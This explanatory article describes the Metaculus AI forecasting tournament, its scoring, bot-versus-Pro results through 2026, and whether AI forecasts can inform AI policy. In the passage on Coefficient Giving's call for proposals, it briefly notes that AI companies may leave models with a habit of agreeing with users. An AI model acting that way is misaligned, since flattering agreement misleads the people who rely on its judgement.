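# The Metaculus AI forecasting tournament and the use of AI forecasts in AI governance

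## What the tournament is and how it compares bots with people

The AI Forecasting Benchmark is a series of tournaments in which bots, computer programs that run on language models, give probabilities for real future events without human help. A paid team of expert human forecasters answers some of the same questions, so the bots can be compared with people at the end of a season. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, started the series in July 2024 and has run it within a wider programme, FutureEval, since February 2026. The questions call for judgmental forecasting, which means giving probabilities where no statistical model or run of data settles the answer, such as whether a company will file for a stock-market listing by a certain date.

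Metaculus, its funder Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025) and outside commentators treat the tournament as a measure of how well AI exercises judgement, a guide to when AI forecasts could inform policy on AI itself, and part of a larger effort to improve public reasoning about the future. Much of this depends on how Metaculus calculates one number, the average gap between a team of ten bots and a team of ten people.

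### Metaculus and its forecasters

Anthony Aguirre, Greg Laughlin and Max Wainwright founded Metaculus in November 2015, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Anyone can register, give a probability for an open question and receive a score once the question "resolves", meaning its answer is settled. The site combines its users' forecasts into a Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. By its own count, Metaculus has collected more than four million predictions on some 24,600 questions, about 11,900 of which have resolved.

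When Metaculus became a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its charter, it said its mission was to build "epistemic infrastructure" that lets people everywhere understand and predict the world's most important problems (Metaculus, 2022). It chose biosecurity, nuclear security, climate change and AI as its main areas. The charter commits it to developing the forecasting community, informing the decisions of people who serve the public good, and widening public access to forecasts. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* argues that pundits get attention for confident claims about the future but are rarely held accountable for them afterwards. Metaculus aims to remedy this by making forecasts public and scoring them.

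Paying clients can set up a private copy of the platform for their own staff, commission a workshop, or hire the platform's Pro Forecasters ("Pros") to answer particular questions with a probability and the reasoning for it. Coefficient Giving commissioned Pro forecasts of the budgets of two large American research funders, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, for fiscal years 2026 to 2028. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention received monthly reports through a respiratory disease season, and Metaculus says Pros revised their forecasts as avian influenza and measles emerged.

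The Pros are also the people the bots are compared with. Metaculus started the Pro programme in 2022, and *Metaculus Year in Review 2022*, by its then chief executive Gaia Dempsey, linked the programme to the uncertainty that followed the outbreak of war in Ukraine. Metaculus picks Pros for their accuracy on the platform and for explaining their forecasts clearly. Its published profiles include Peter Wildeford, who co-founded the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy; a former research fellow at Coefficient Giving; and a geopolitical analyst who advises on the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. They resemble superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's term for people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. A bot that matches this small, selected group therefore forecasts much better than the ordinary Metaculus user, and outperforms the ordinary person by even more.

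### From four contests to FutureEval

The first contest opened on 8 July 2024. In its announcement, Metaculus judged AI forecasts to be well below human accuracy but catching up, and wanted to know how quickly. Forecasting looked like a good test of AI because accurate forecasts require a mixture of abilities and the sense to apply the right one, and because developers cannot train a model on answers that nobody knows yet. Besides accuracy, Metaculus planned to look at calibration (whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) and logical consistency, among other things.

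Metaculus originally planned four quarterly contests, each with $30,000 in prizes. Only bot accounts could enter forecasts. Five to ten yes-or-no questions opened every day and stayed open for 24 hours. Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in early 2025 and later replaced the quarterly contests with four-month seasons.

FutureEval now has several parts that measure different things. The main one is still the seasonal bot tournament, which starts every January, May and September, with a $50,000 prize pool and 300 to 500 questions. MiniBench is a $1,000 contest with about 60 questions that restarts every two weeks, mainly to give bot makers quick feedback. Software writes and resolves the MiniBench questions, so Metaculus expects the results to be somewhat noisier.

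Metaculus also has a model leaderboard, for which it runs the major language models itself on most of the site's open questions, giving each the same short prompt and usually the same news search service. It converts the results into a skill score, with OpenAI's GPT-4o arbitrarily set at zero, and counts only forecasts from a model's first year of forecasting, because performance tends to fall as training data ages. The leaderboard shows roughly what a model can do with little help, while the tournament shows what it can do with the best scaffold entrants have built, meaning the code that makes the model search, reason in steps and combine several attempts. A bot can therefore do well in the tournament because of its model, its scaffold or both.

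The tournament compares bots with two human baselines. One is the Community Prediction, which is available for the some of the tournament questions that also appear on the main site. The other, which is harder to beat, comes from the Pros, who forecast about 100 questions in a season. Metaculus has published the Pro comparison for six seasons: the four quarterly contests of 2024 and 2025 and the spring and summer seasons of 2026. Wilson reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) that the field has grown to 274 bots.

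### One season, step by step

The spring 2026 season, which ran from 7 January to 15 April, shows the procedure. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the details.

Metaculus staff wrote some of the tournament's questions and took others from the main site. They asked 327 and later annulled 30, leaving 297. A little over half were yes-or-no questions, just under a third were numeric, and the rest were multiple choice. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. About two thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolved No, close to the usual share on the site, so forecasters who lean toward predicting the status quo have an advantage.

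A new question opened every two hours, day and night, and closed after 90 minutes. That schedule makes it hard for a person to adjust a bot's forecasts by hand. The rules allow owners to improve their bots during the season, but an owner's own opinion on a question must not influence the forecast. The 2024 rules also barred owners from previewing a bot's answers to open questions and then adjusting the bot. They let bots consult anything generally available to human forecasters, including published forecasts on other platforms.

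Each forecast must come with a written explanation. In the first contest, bots posted it as a private note so that rivals could not copy it, and Metaculus made the note public once the question had closed. A forecast without an explanation did not count. The tournament scores only the probability, not the quality of the explanation, which makes it different from the work that clients pay Pros to do. Prize winners must also share their code or describe how the bot works, and the spring 2026 rules for Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* added that staff may inspect the code.

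Ten Pros forecast in a private tournament that the bots could not see. Metaculus drew their questions at random from each week's upcoming bot questions, with some adjustments to spread out the schedule. The Pros received 100 questions, of which 99 counted. They had three days for each one, and they could read each other's forecasts and argue in the comments. The bots answered the same question in the last hour and a half of those three days, and the Pros could not see the bots' forecasts. For both groups, only the forecast standing at the close counted. The Pros therefore had far more time and could discuss the questions, but the bots always worked from the latest news. A Pro who answered on the first day and never updated the forecast would have missed two days of news.

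Metaculus chose the bot team by ranking the bots on the questions that only bots answered (198 after annulments) and taking the top ten. It left out the 99 questions shared with the Pros, which it used to compare the two teams. With 111 bots from outside makers and more than 60 of Metaculus's own, some will rank highly through luck, and choosing the team on the same 99 questions would have counted that luck as skill. The ranking uses the sum of a bot's scores, not the average, so a bot cannot qualify on a few lucky answers. Under this method, two bots from the overall top ten, cassi and jonahSingerbot, missed the team, and laertes and nostreambot took their places.

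Metaculus then merges each team's forecasts into one, using the same method for both teams. For a yes-or-no question it takes the median, which with ten forecasts lies midway between the fifth and the sixth, so one extreme forecast barely moves it. For a multiple-choice question it takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For a numeric question, where every forecaster submits a probability distribution, it averages the distributions. If a member misses a question, Metaculus leaves that member out of the team forecast for it.

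### How the scores work

All the scores come from the logarithmic score, which Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines as

log score = ln(P)

where P is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that actually happened. A forecaster who gave it 100% scores 0, and anything less gives a negative number. The penalty grows steeply near the bottom. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and costs 2.3 if it does not.

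The score uses a logarithm so that forecasters do best, on average, by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose they are asked whether a fair die will land on six, which has a chance of about 17%. If the score were just the probability given to the correct answer, a forecast of 5% would average 0.80 and a forecast of 17% would average 0.72, so forecasters would score better by exaggerating. Under the logarithmic score, the averages are −0.54 for 5%, −0.45 for 17% and −0.50 for 30%, so the accurate forecast scores best. Statisticians call such a scoring rule "proper".

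Some questions are much harder than others, so a raw log score reveals little about skill. The peer score deals with this by comparing forecasters on the same question:

peer score = 100 × the average of [ln(p) − ln(pᵢ)] over all the other forecasters

Here p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome and pᵢ is the probability that another forecaster gave to it. If three bots give an event probabilities of 90%, 70% and 50% and it happens, their peer scores are about +42, +4 and −46. The scores on a question always sum to zero, so a peer score depends on who else is forecasting, and +15 is harder to earn against strong bots than against weak ones. On the main site, the Community Prediction has an average peer score of 14.8, enough to place it among the ten best accounts in every two-year period since 2016.

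With only two participants, the peer score becomes the head-to-head score, the one that Metaculus uses for bots against Pros. If the event happens, it is

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

If the event does not happen, the same formula applies to the probabilities that the teams gave to No. A score of zero means the bots and humans tied on that question, and a negative score means the bots did worse. Numeric questions use the height of the forecast distribution at the true value instead of a probability. Metaculus adds a small constant to every numeric distribution to prevent extreme scores. Its software also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the permitted range, so the very worst numeric answers from bots are never scored. The site's interface also stops humans from submitting such forecasts.

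Suppose the Pros forecast 80% and the bots forecast 70%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8), or −13.4. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.3/0.2), or +40.5, because they gave that outcome a 30% chance and the Pros gave it only 20%. If the correct probability is 80%, the bots lose about 2.6 points on average. The table repeats this calculation for other bot forecasts, keeping both the Pros' forecast and the correct probability at 80%.

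| Bots say | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −47.0 | +91.6 | −19.3 |
| 60% | −28.8 | +69.3 | −9.2 |
| 70% | −13.4 | +40.5 | −2.6 |
| 90% | +11.8 | −69.3 | −4.4 |
| 95% | +17.2 | −138.6 | −14.0 |

An average gap of 20 points is therefore large. A team would lose about that much by answering 50% whenever the true probability was 80%. A gap of two or three points corresponds to being ten percentage points off. The scoring penalizes overconfidence more than caution, so if the true probability is 80%, a forecast of 95% loses more points than one of 60%, although 95% is closer.

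The table also shows how much luck affects the score on a single question. In the 70% case the bots either lose 13 points or gain 40, and the 2.6 points that reflect skill are small compared with that swing. If all 99 questions in a season were like this one and independent, the average score would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. Even if the pros were better by ten percentage points on every question, more often than not their lead would not be statistically significant.

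Real questions can produce larger scores. When Metaculus asked whether Elon Musk would attend the 2025 Super Bowl, the Pros gave a 78% probability and the bots 20%, and Musk did not attend. The formula gives the bots about +129 points for that question. In a season of 99 questions, that would move the average by 1.3 points, roughly the Pros' entire lead in spring 2026.

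## Does the tournament measure how well AI exercises judgement?

The bot team trailed the Pros by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by about a quarter of a point in summer 2026. If the tournament measures judgement, AI has gone from clearly worse than expert forecasters to roughly level with them in little more than a year.

### What the questions demand

Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026) describes forecasting as a test of how well a system finds information, models the world and judges under uncertainty. For example, one spring 2026 question asked for the average US price of regular gasoline in April. A bot had to look up the current price, work out what could move it, and decide how likely a jump was. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus has its own bots take similar steps by prompting them to write down, before answering, how much time is left, what the outcome would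 be if nothing changed, and one scenario that leads to Yes and one that leads to No.

The tournament's questions have not resolved when models forecast them, so models cannot have memorised the answers, as they might have in tests on resolved questions. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reviews several claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters, all of which relied on tests of the latter kind. For example, Phan and colleagues' system beat the human crowd on 177 resolved Metaculus questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 against 0.0952. (The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better.) But the system won only because of a statistical correction that was not applied to the crowd's forecasts. Without it, the system scored 0.0999, and Halawi found that the result did not replicate on a different set of questions.

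Even on open questions, a bot could do well more through research than through judgement. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) argues that judgement matters less to forecasting than it once seemed to. People often use judgement in place of analysis they don't have time to do, and a language model can do a week's worth of human research in half an hour. For one question, an AI agent from Preseen, a forecasting company de Neufville works with, read PDF files of Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

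Metaculus' experiments suggest that reasoning also affects scores. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots. The bots in each pair used the same model and prompt, but one reasoned for longer, and that bot scored higher in all eight pairs. If extra reasoning made no difference and the pairs were independent, this would happen about once in 256 tries, but the pairs all answered the same questions, so they are not fully independent. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points at high effort and 4.6 at its standard setting, with the same news service both times. Results a year earlier were mixed, and OpenAI's o3 did worse with more reasoning.

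A forecaster can still win on a single question with weak reasoning. Metaculus gives the example of a question about how its bots would place in one of the site's cups. The Pros gave a probability of 0.7%, the bots 81%, and the event happened. One Pro had checked the standings, found two of the bots in 277th and 299th place, and expected them to stay there. By its own account, one of the bots couldn't find the rankings and relied on the general trend in AI. The head-to-head formula gives the bots about +475 points for that question, enough to raise their average over a 100-question season by almost five points.

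### Six seasons of results

Each comparison between the bot team and the Pro team used roughly 100 shared questions (93 in the second quarter of 2025, 99 in spring 2026).

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 0.036 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 0.079 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 0.001 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 0.00001 (one-sided) |
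| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 0.247 (one-sided) |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 | 0.935 (two-sided) |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the teams were equally good. Spring's p-value covers only gaps in the Pros' favour, while summer's, from Wilson, covers gaps in either direction. Doubling spring's gives 0.49, which can be compared with summer's 0.935. The summer interval in the table is estimated from the score and its p-value.

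The Pros clearly won three of the first four seasons, and the bots showed no sign of catching up. Metaculus pointed out in 2025 that the true gap might have stayed at 15 points throughout. The bots were probably improving, though. A simple in-house bot running GPT-4o, which Metaculus changed only slightly, fell from 4th of 55 in the first season to 82nd of 96 in the fourth as better bots entered. Metaculus suspected that the Pros had also improved, mostly by learning to work as a team, and that the numeric and multiple-choice questions it introduced in 2025 had hurt the bots' results.

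The improvement of almost 19 points by spring 2026 is about four standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The mix of questions does not explain it either. Spring had fewer multiple-choice questions, on which the bots had done worst, but the 2025 bots would still have scored about −18.7 on the spring mix if they had kept their average score on each type of question. The Pros also had a day longer for each question in spring than in 2025.

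No measurement is available from the period when the bots caught up. Metaculus held a bot tournament in fall 2025, but its later reports include no comparison with Pros for that season and no explanation for the omission. The gap may have closed gradually or all at once.

In mid-2026, Metaculus still wrote that the Pros had led every season "by a large margin", but its published comparisons then ran only to June 2025. Its spring results, published in September, and its summer results, published on 1 December, have since made that statement out of date.

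### A tie or a small lead?

With about 100 questions, Metaculus can easily detect a gap of 20 points but can hardly detect a gap of one or two. Spring's interval runs from −4.87 to 2.37, so the data fit a real Pro lead of almost five points, a tie, or a small bot lead. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many shared questions, roughly 400 instead of 99, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. The Pros would then have to answer about as many questions as the bots do in a whole season. A lead of 1.25 points would need about 830 questions, or more than eight seasons, to become statistically significant, and a lead of 0.26 points would need about 19,000 questions.

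The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but its interval is nearly twice as wide, so it is weaker evidence that the teams are level. Pooling the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a Pro lead of about one point, with an interval from a Pro lead of roughly four points to an AI lead of roughly two. The Pros are therefore very unlikely still to have a ten-point lead, but a lead of three or four points is possible.

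The interval for spring is less than half as wide as the one for the second quarter of 2025, although the number of questions hardly changed, so the scores on individual questions must have varied much less. Either the two teams now tend to give similar forecasts, or spring had more questions on which both were nearly certain.

The Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions. That makes their win look more decisive than the 1.25-point margin does, but a team can win most questions just by being more confident. If the true probability is 80%, a team that always says 95% will outscore a team that says 80% four times out of five, but score lower on average because it loses so many points when it is wrong. In spring, the bots won fewer questions than the Pros but by larger margins.

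The Pros look slightly better when forecasters are compared individually. All ten Pros beat every bot in the second quarter of 2025, and nine of ten did in spring 2026. Wilson reports that in summer, four Pros beat every bot and Pros took six of the top ten places. These rankings are noisier than the team scores because with more competitors, someone is more likely to place too high by luck.

The near-parity with the Pro team was also achieved by a carefully chosen team of bots. The top spring bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team on its own, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, though the difference could be noise. Adding weak bots clearly lowers a team's score, and all 274 summer bots together scored −12.08.

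### How much of the score comes from the model

Metaculus enters its own simple bots in every tournament. Most of them search the news, run the same prompt of about 30 lines five times and submit the combined answer, so they differ mainly in which model they use. The best bot finished 4th, 6th, 1st and 2nd in the first four seasons. After the fourth, Metaculus concluded that the model mattered most and that scaffolding added marginal gains.

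By the next season this had started to change. The best bot with the standard set-up came 14th of 134 in fall 2025, and in spring 2026, for the first time, no in-house bot reached the top ten. The highest-placed one, which ran GPT-5.1, came 18th of 173. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* offers the explanation that scaffolding makes a much larger difference once everyone uses a frontier model. Of the 39 developers who answered the survey after the fall season, 34 used one.

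Metaculus estimates that good scaffolding is worth about nine months of model progress. In fall 2025, the five best scaffolded bots beat the in-house baseline by 5 to 11 points per question. Simple bots were gaining about 0.9 points a month from better models, so an eight-point lead equals about nine months of progress, and the full range equals six to twelve months. The estimate is probably somewhat too high, because Metaculus picked the five bots after seeing the results and some of their lead will have been luck.

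The spring ranking has a similar problem, because outside developers could switch to a newer model during the season, while Metaculus did not update the models in its own bots. Nine of the ten best-placed outside developers who answered the spring survey used GPT-5.4, while the strongest in-house bots ran on GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Some of the gap between 18th place and the top ten must come from newer models.

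The rise in scores from −20 to about zero reflects better scaffolds as well as better models. Three of the ten bots on the 2025 team were Metaculus' own simple bots, and the spring 2026 team had none.

The model leaderboard uses a fixed prompt, so it comes closer to isolating the model's own ability. In May 2026 its best model was about 16 points behind the Pros, and Metaculus calculated that a straight-line trend would close the gap around June 2027. Metaculus acknowledges that a straight line is a crude way to forecast AI progress. On this evidence, some elaborate systems had caught up with the Pros by 2026, but a model with a short prompt and a news search had not.

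### Other human opponents

Results from a second benchmark, ForecastBench, also suggest parity. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from the company Cassi AI was about as accurate as the median forecast of a group of superforecasters. A test of whether the two were equally accurate gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41, which is compatible with a tie but does not prove it. In October 2025, the institute's trend line had implied parity around November 2026.

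ForecastBench asks only yes-or-no questions. Software generates half of them from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and the rest come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that many of the market questions are easy to answer from a database, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup or whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is reasonable. It also applies to some extent to Metaculus, whose spring questions included where March 2026 would rank in the global temperature record.

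Good Judgment also suspects that the systems copy market prices. The forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, for instance, correlated with the prices at 0.994. *The Copier Line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's market questions, found that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the market price they had seen, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system may be able to match superforecasters on such questions by doing little more than repeating the price.

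The human forecasts are also old. The superforecasters' adjusted score has stayed the same since July 2024, according to *The Copier Line*, while AI systems keep answering new questions. To compare them, the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust for how hard the different questions were, and it warns that this becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026.

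Metaculus avoids this problem because its Pros answer the same questions as the bots in the same week. The Pros can also use current AI tools. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo raised forecasting accuracy by 24 to 28%. Matching the Pros of 2026 is therefore probably harder than matching the superforecasters of 2024, but the tournament does not compare AI with unaided human judgement. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually on spring's shared questions, a bot called cassi, presumably from the same company, averaged 17.4 points, while the ten Pros' averages ranged from 18.6 to 25.3. Cassi's interval overlaps with all of theirs, but its lower average does not support the idea that AI has overtaken the Pros.

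The Metaculus Cup, the site's most popular tournament for people, provides a rougher check. Bots can enter but cannot win prizes. The best of Metaculus' simple bots placed respectably, coming 37th of 551 in summer 2025, 23rd of 539 in fall 2025 and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. Much of this came from answering more questions than most entrants did. The spring bot ranked 33rd of the 54 entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

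More elaborate bots have done better. In the spring 2026 cup, people took the first two places and Preseen's AI came third. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) called this a "statistical dead heat" after about fifty questions. On 20 August, with the summer cup still running, a bot named laertes led with 661 points, ahead of two people with 621 and 588. Bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville compares such standings to exhibition results. The fall cup runs until 1 January 2027.

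### Is there a ceiling?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, particularly people working in teams with simple software. They argue that chance accounts for much of the error in such forecasts and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. Alexander expects AI to surpass the best humans and treats the coming seasons as a test of their prediction.

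The results so far fit both views. A bot team would score near zero against the Pros whether it was about to overtake them or had reached a lasting limit. Only a lasting bot lead on geopolitical questions would count against Narayanan and Kapoor, and those questions are only part of the tournament, which also covers sport, share prices and the weather.

Alexander also cites founders' claims about trading profits. One said that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them. But people whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it at a conference, and a fast trader can profit from news without being a better judge of what will happen. The claims also fit poorly with the finding that no forecaster on ForecastBench demonstrably beat the market price.

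Narayanan and Kapoor did not say how large a lead would be meaningful. This matters because the Pros answer few questions, which makes small leads hard to detect. If scores vary as much as they did in spring 2026, one season is enough to reliably detect a bot lead of about five points. Detecting a two-point lead would take around 650 shared questions, or more than two years of tournaments at the current pace.

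## Can AI forecasts help people govern AI?

Even if AI forecasts never become more accurate than the Pros', they could be useful to policymakers because they are so much cheaper. Alexander asked FutureSearch, a forecasting company, how likely it was that the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. Its system gave an estimate of 7% after five minutes, cited 212 sources and used $8 of credit. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave a range of 5 to 10%. The agreement does not prove that any of them is right. Alexander notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that a team of superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost thousands of dollars. At $8 a question, a government office could ask about every option it is considering, and ask again whenever the news changes.

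In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Scaling Superforecasting*, about three weeks into the first tournament in 2024, Metaculus chief executive Deger Turan said that Metaculus wants to bring "epistemic security" to the way people picture the future. Turan compared the site to a Wikipedia about events that haven't happened yet, and gave the example of a funder with $50 million to spend on a problem such as AI risk. The funder would need many linked forecasts to compare the possible uses of the money. Metaculus does not have enough human forecasters to take on thousands of new questions a day, but bots could provide a starting point. *Forecasting with LLMs*, an EA Forum post from the same year, argued that forecasts slightly worse than a human crowd's would still help in fields such as intelligence analysis, where analysts are short of time.

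Coefficient Giving applies this argument to AI policy in its *Request for Proposals*, a call for projects on AI and reasoning. It expects the scientists and executives who build AI, and the policymakers who decide on regulations and treaties, to face many important decisions about AI, often under time pressure, and to make serious mistakes. As a remedy, it proposes AI-assisted epistemics, the use of AI tools to help people and institutions form more accurate beliefs. It thinks AI companies will fix glaring factual errors for commercial reasons, but may leave subtler faults, such as a habit of agreeing with users, because users like it.

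### From a probability to a decision

Suppose a government is deciding whether to make AI companies pay for outside security tests before they release their most capable models. Officials worry that AI agents will break into other companies' systems, and estimate that a major break-in would cost $5 billion. An AI forecaster puts the chance of one next year at 8% without the rule and 5% with it. On average, the rule would then prevent $150 million of damage (3% of $5 billion), so it is worth having if the tests cost $100 million. But if the chance with the rule is really 7%, the rule would prevent only $50 million of damage on average, which is less than the tests cost.

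An error of two percentage points is therefore enough to reverse the decision. Under the tournament's head-to-head formula, a team that forecasts 5% when the correct probability is 7% loses an average of 0.4 points per question. Metaculus would need more than 2,000 such questions, or over 20 seasons, to distinguish that loss from bad luck. Even if a bot team tied with the Pros, either team or both could be wrong by enough to mislead the officials.

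The officials also have to ask the right question. Coefficient Giving distinguishes accurate forecasts, which score well once the answer is known, from relevant ones, which concern something important and help someone choose what to do. If a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, that matters to millions of people but gives most of them no clear reason to act differently. A forecast of emissions under a particular carbon tax is more relevant, because a government can decide whether to impose that tax. Similarly, the 8% forecast is little use to the officials until they can compare it with the 5%.

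Metaculus scores bots only on accuracy, so a bot could win the tournament by predicting petrol prices and Tesla deliveries without making any forecast that a policymaker could use. Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* calls choosing questions that inform real decisions "the part no leaderboard measures". Good Judgment has a commercial reason to stress this, but Turan made much the same point on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, saying that "usefulness is a whole different paradigm than accuracy".

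Officials may also refuse to act on a forecast without an explanation. Turan recalled a conversation in Taiwan about a forecast that China would threaten the island's electricity grid. The probability had jumped from 30% to 40% with no comments underneath. Someone working on the issue for the government said they could not take the forecast into account without knowing the reason for the change. The tournament didn't score the bots' explanations, so its results don't show whether they would satisfy such an official.

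Coefficient Giving wants AI tools that write better explanations and split vague questions into ones that forecasters can answer. "Would testing make AI safer?" could become questions about how many serious flaws the testers would find, how many of them the companies would fix, and how many break-ins would exploit the unfixed ones. *CruxBench* (2026) is a benchmark for a related skill, identifying what future information would be most useful for a forecast before the outcome is known. An event is worth watching for if it is reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot.

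### Conditional forecasts

The 5% in the example is a conditional forecast, the probability of one event given that another happens. Such forecasts are hard to check, because if the government rejects the rule, nobody can score the forecast of what would have happened under it. Prediction markets have to refund the bets in such cases, and Alexander gives this as one reason they rarely offer conditional questions.

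AI systems will answer conditional questions on demand, but they may not answer them well. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this around late 2025 and found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander gives no figures, but writes that the systems seemed not to fully understand the concept. Researchers at the institute told Alexander that they expected gradual improvement, but that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions. They would not guess whether it was better than the average smart person. The institute is preparing a new benchmark, which is needed because models have improved a great deal since the test. Until the results are available, the bots' near-parity with the Pros on ordinary questions only weakly supports the 5%.

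### Causes and coincidences

Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Alexander imagines asking in 2025 whether the economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. Voters may choose the Democrats because the economy is already bad, and it may then stay bad. A forecaster would be right to expect a worse economy after a Democratic win, even if the Democrats did nothing to cause it. Statisticians call this problem confounding. Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be:

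| Economy at the election | Chance of this | Chance the Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy in 2027, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 50% | 40% | 20% |

The Democrats win 60% of the time, and in two thirds of those cases the economy is already bad. The chance of a bad economy in 2027 is 53% if the Democrats win (two thirds of 70% plus one third of 20%) and about 33% if the Republicans win. Both forecasts are correct, but a voter who read the difference as the effect of electing Democrats would be wrong, because in this example the winner does not affect the economy.

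The testing rule has the same problem. Governments are more likely to require tests after a serious break-in, or when they expect one. A correct conditional forecast could therefore show more break-ins with the rule than without it, even if the rule prevents some. The officials need a causal forecast, an estimate of how much the rule itself would change the outcome.

Researchers at the institute suggested to Alexander that AI could build a causal forecast out of many conditional ones. It would forecast the outcome under every combination of the other variables that matter, such as the state of the economy, and then change only the policy. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for AI. The method works only if the forecaster thinks of the right variables and doesn't hold constant anything the policy is supposed to change. For example,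 if testing works by getting companies to fix flaws, a comparison that holds the number of flaws constant will hide the benefit.

The forecasts for the combinations must also be consistent with each other. Turan told The Cognitive Revolution in 2024 that bots had given probabilities for different ranges of measles cases that added up to well over 100%, though newer systems may do better. FutureSearch already sells a separate tool for choices that its users control. Its *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes the tool as handling "a causal question rather than a correlational one". Alexander reports that no studies exist of how well this kind of approach works.

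Researchers can check a causal forecast about a computer game by rerunning the game, which they can't do with an election. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilizations build cities, develop technology and fight. The researchers stopped each game at turn 60, gave AI models a report on the state of the game and asked about later turns, for example whether a civilization would have more than 25 cities at turn 240. They then copied the saved game, changed one thing, such as switching a civilization's government to a republic or giving it 500 gold, and let the game continue.

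All nine models in the main comparison forecast the changed games slightly better, on average, when told about the change. The gains, from 0.013 to 0.062, were small compared with the models' average Brier scores of 0.220 to 0.313 on ordinary yes-or-no questions about the game. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so the weaker models did worse than that even on ordinary questions. They could read the reports almost perfectly, so their difficulty was with forecasting.

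In a separate trial, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 without a condition and 0.360 when told that a civilization had become a republic. When the researchers added a condition with no real content, the score was 0.165, so the conditional wording alone did not cause the worse score. Lee and colleagues present these trials as demonstrations and warn that Freeciv's computer players follow fixed rules, unlike real opponents. The trials are too small to establish how good AI is at causal forecasting, but they show that a model that forecasts fairly well without a condition can do much worse when asked about an intervention.

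In the games, the model's longest-range forecasts also underestimated the risk of low treasuries, a weakness that matters for planning against disasters. The model gave each civilization's treasury only a 10% chance of falling below a certain level, but about half of them did.

### Forecasting AI progress

The forecast of AI break-ins also depends on how capable AI will be next year, which forecasters have predicted poorly in the past. Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. The table gives some of the misses. Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's.

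| What forecasters predicted | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
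| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

AI forecasters made the same kind of mistake. According to Alexander, in summer 2026 top human and AI superforecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. One miss like that could be bad luck, since events with a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. So many misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck, although they are not independent. Todd had expected the faster progress that began in 2024 to slow partway back to its old rate, but it did not. Anyone who made that mistake would have forecast too low on most of the questions in the table.

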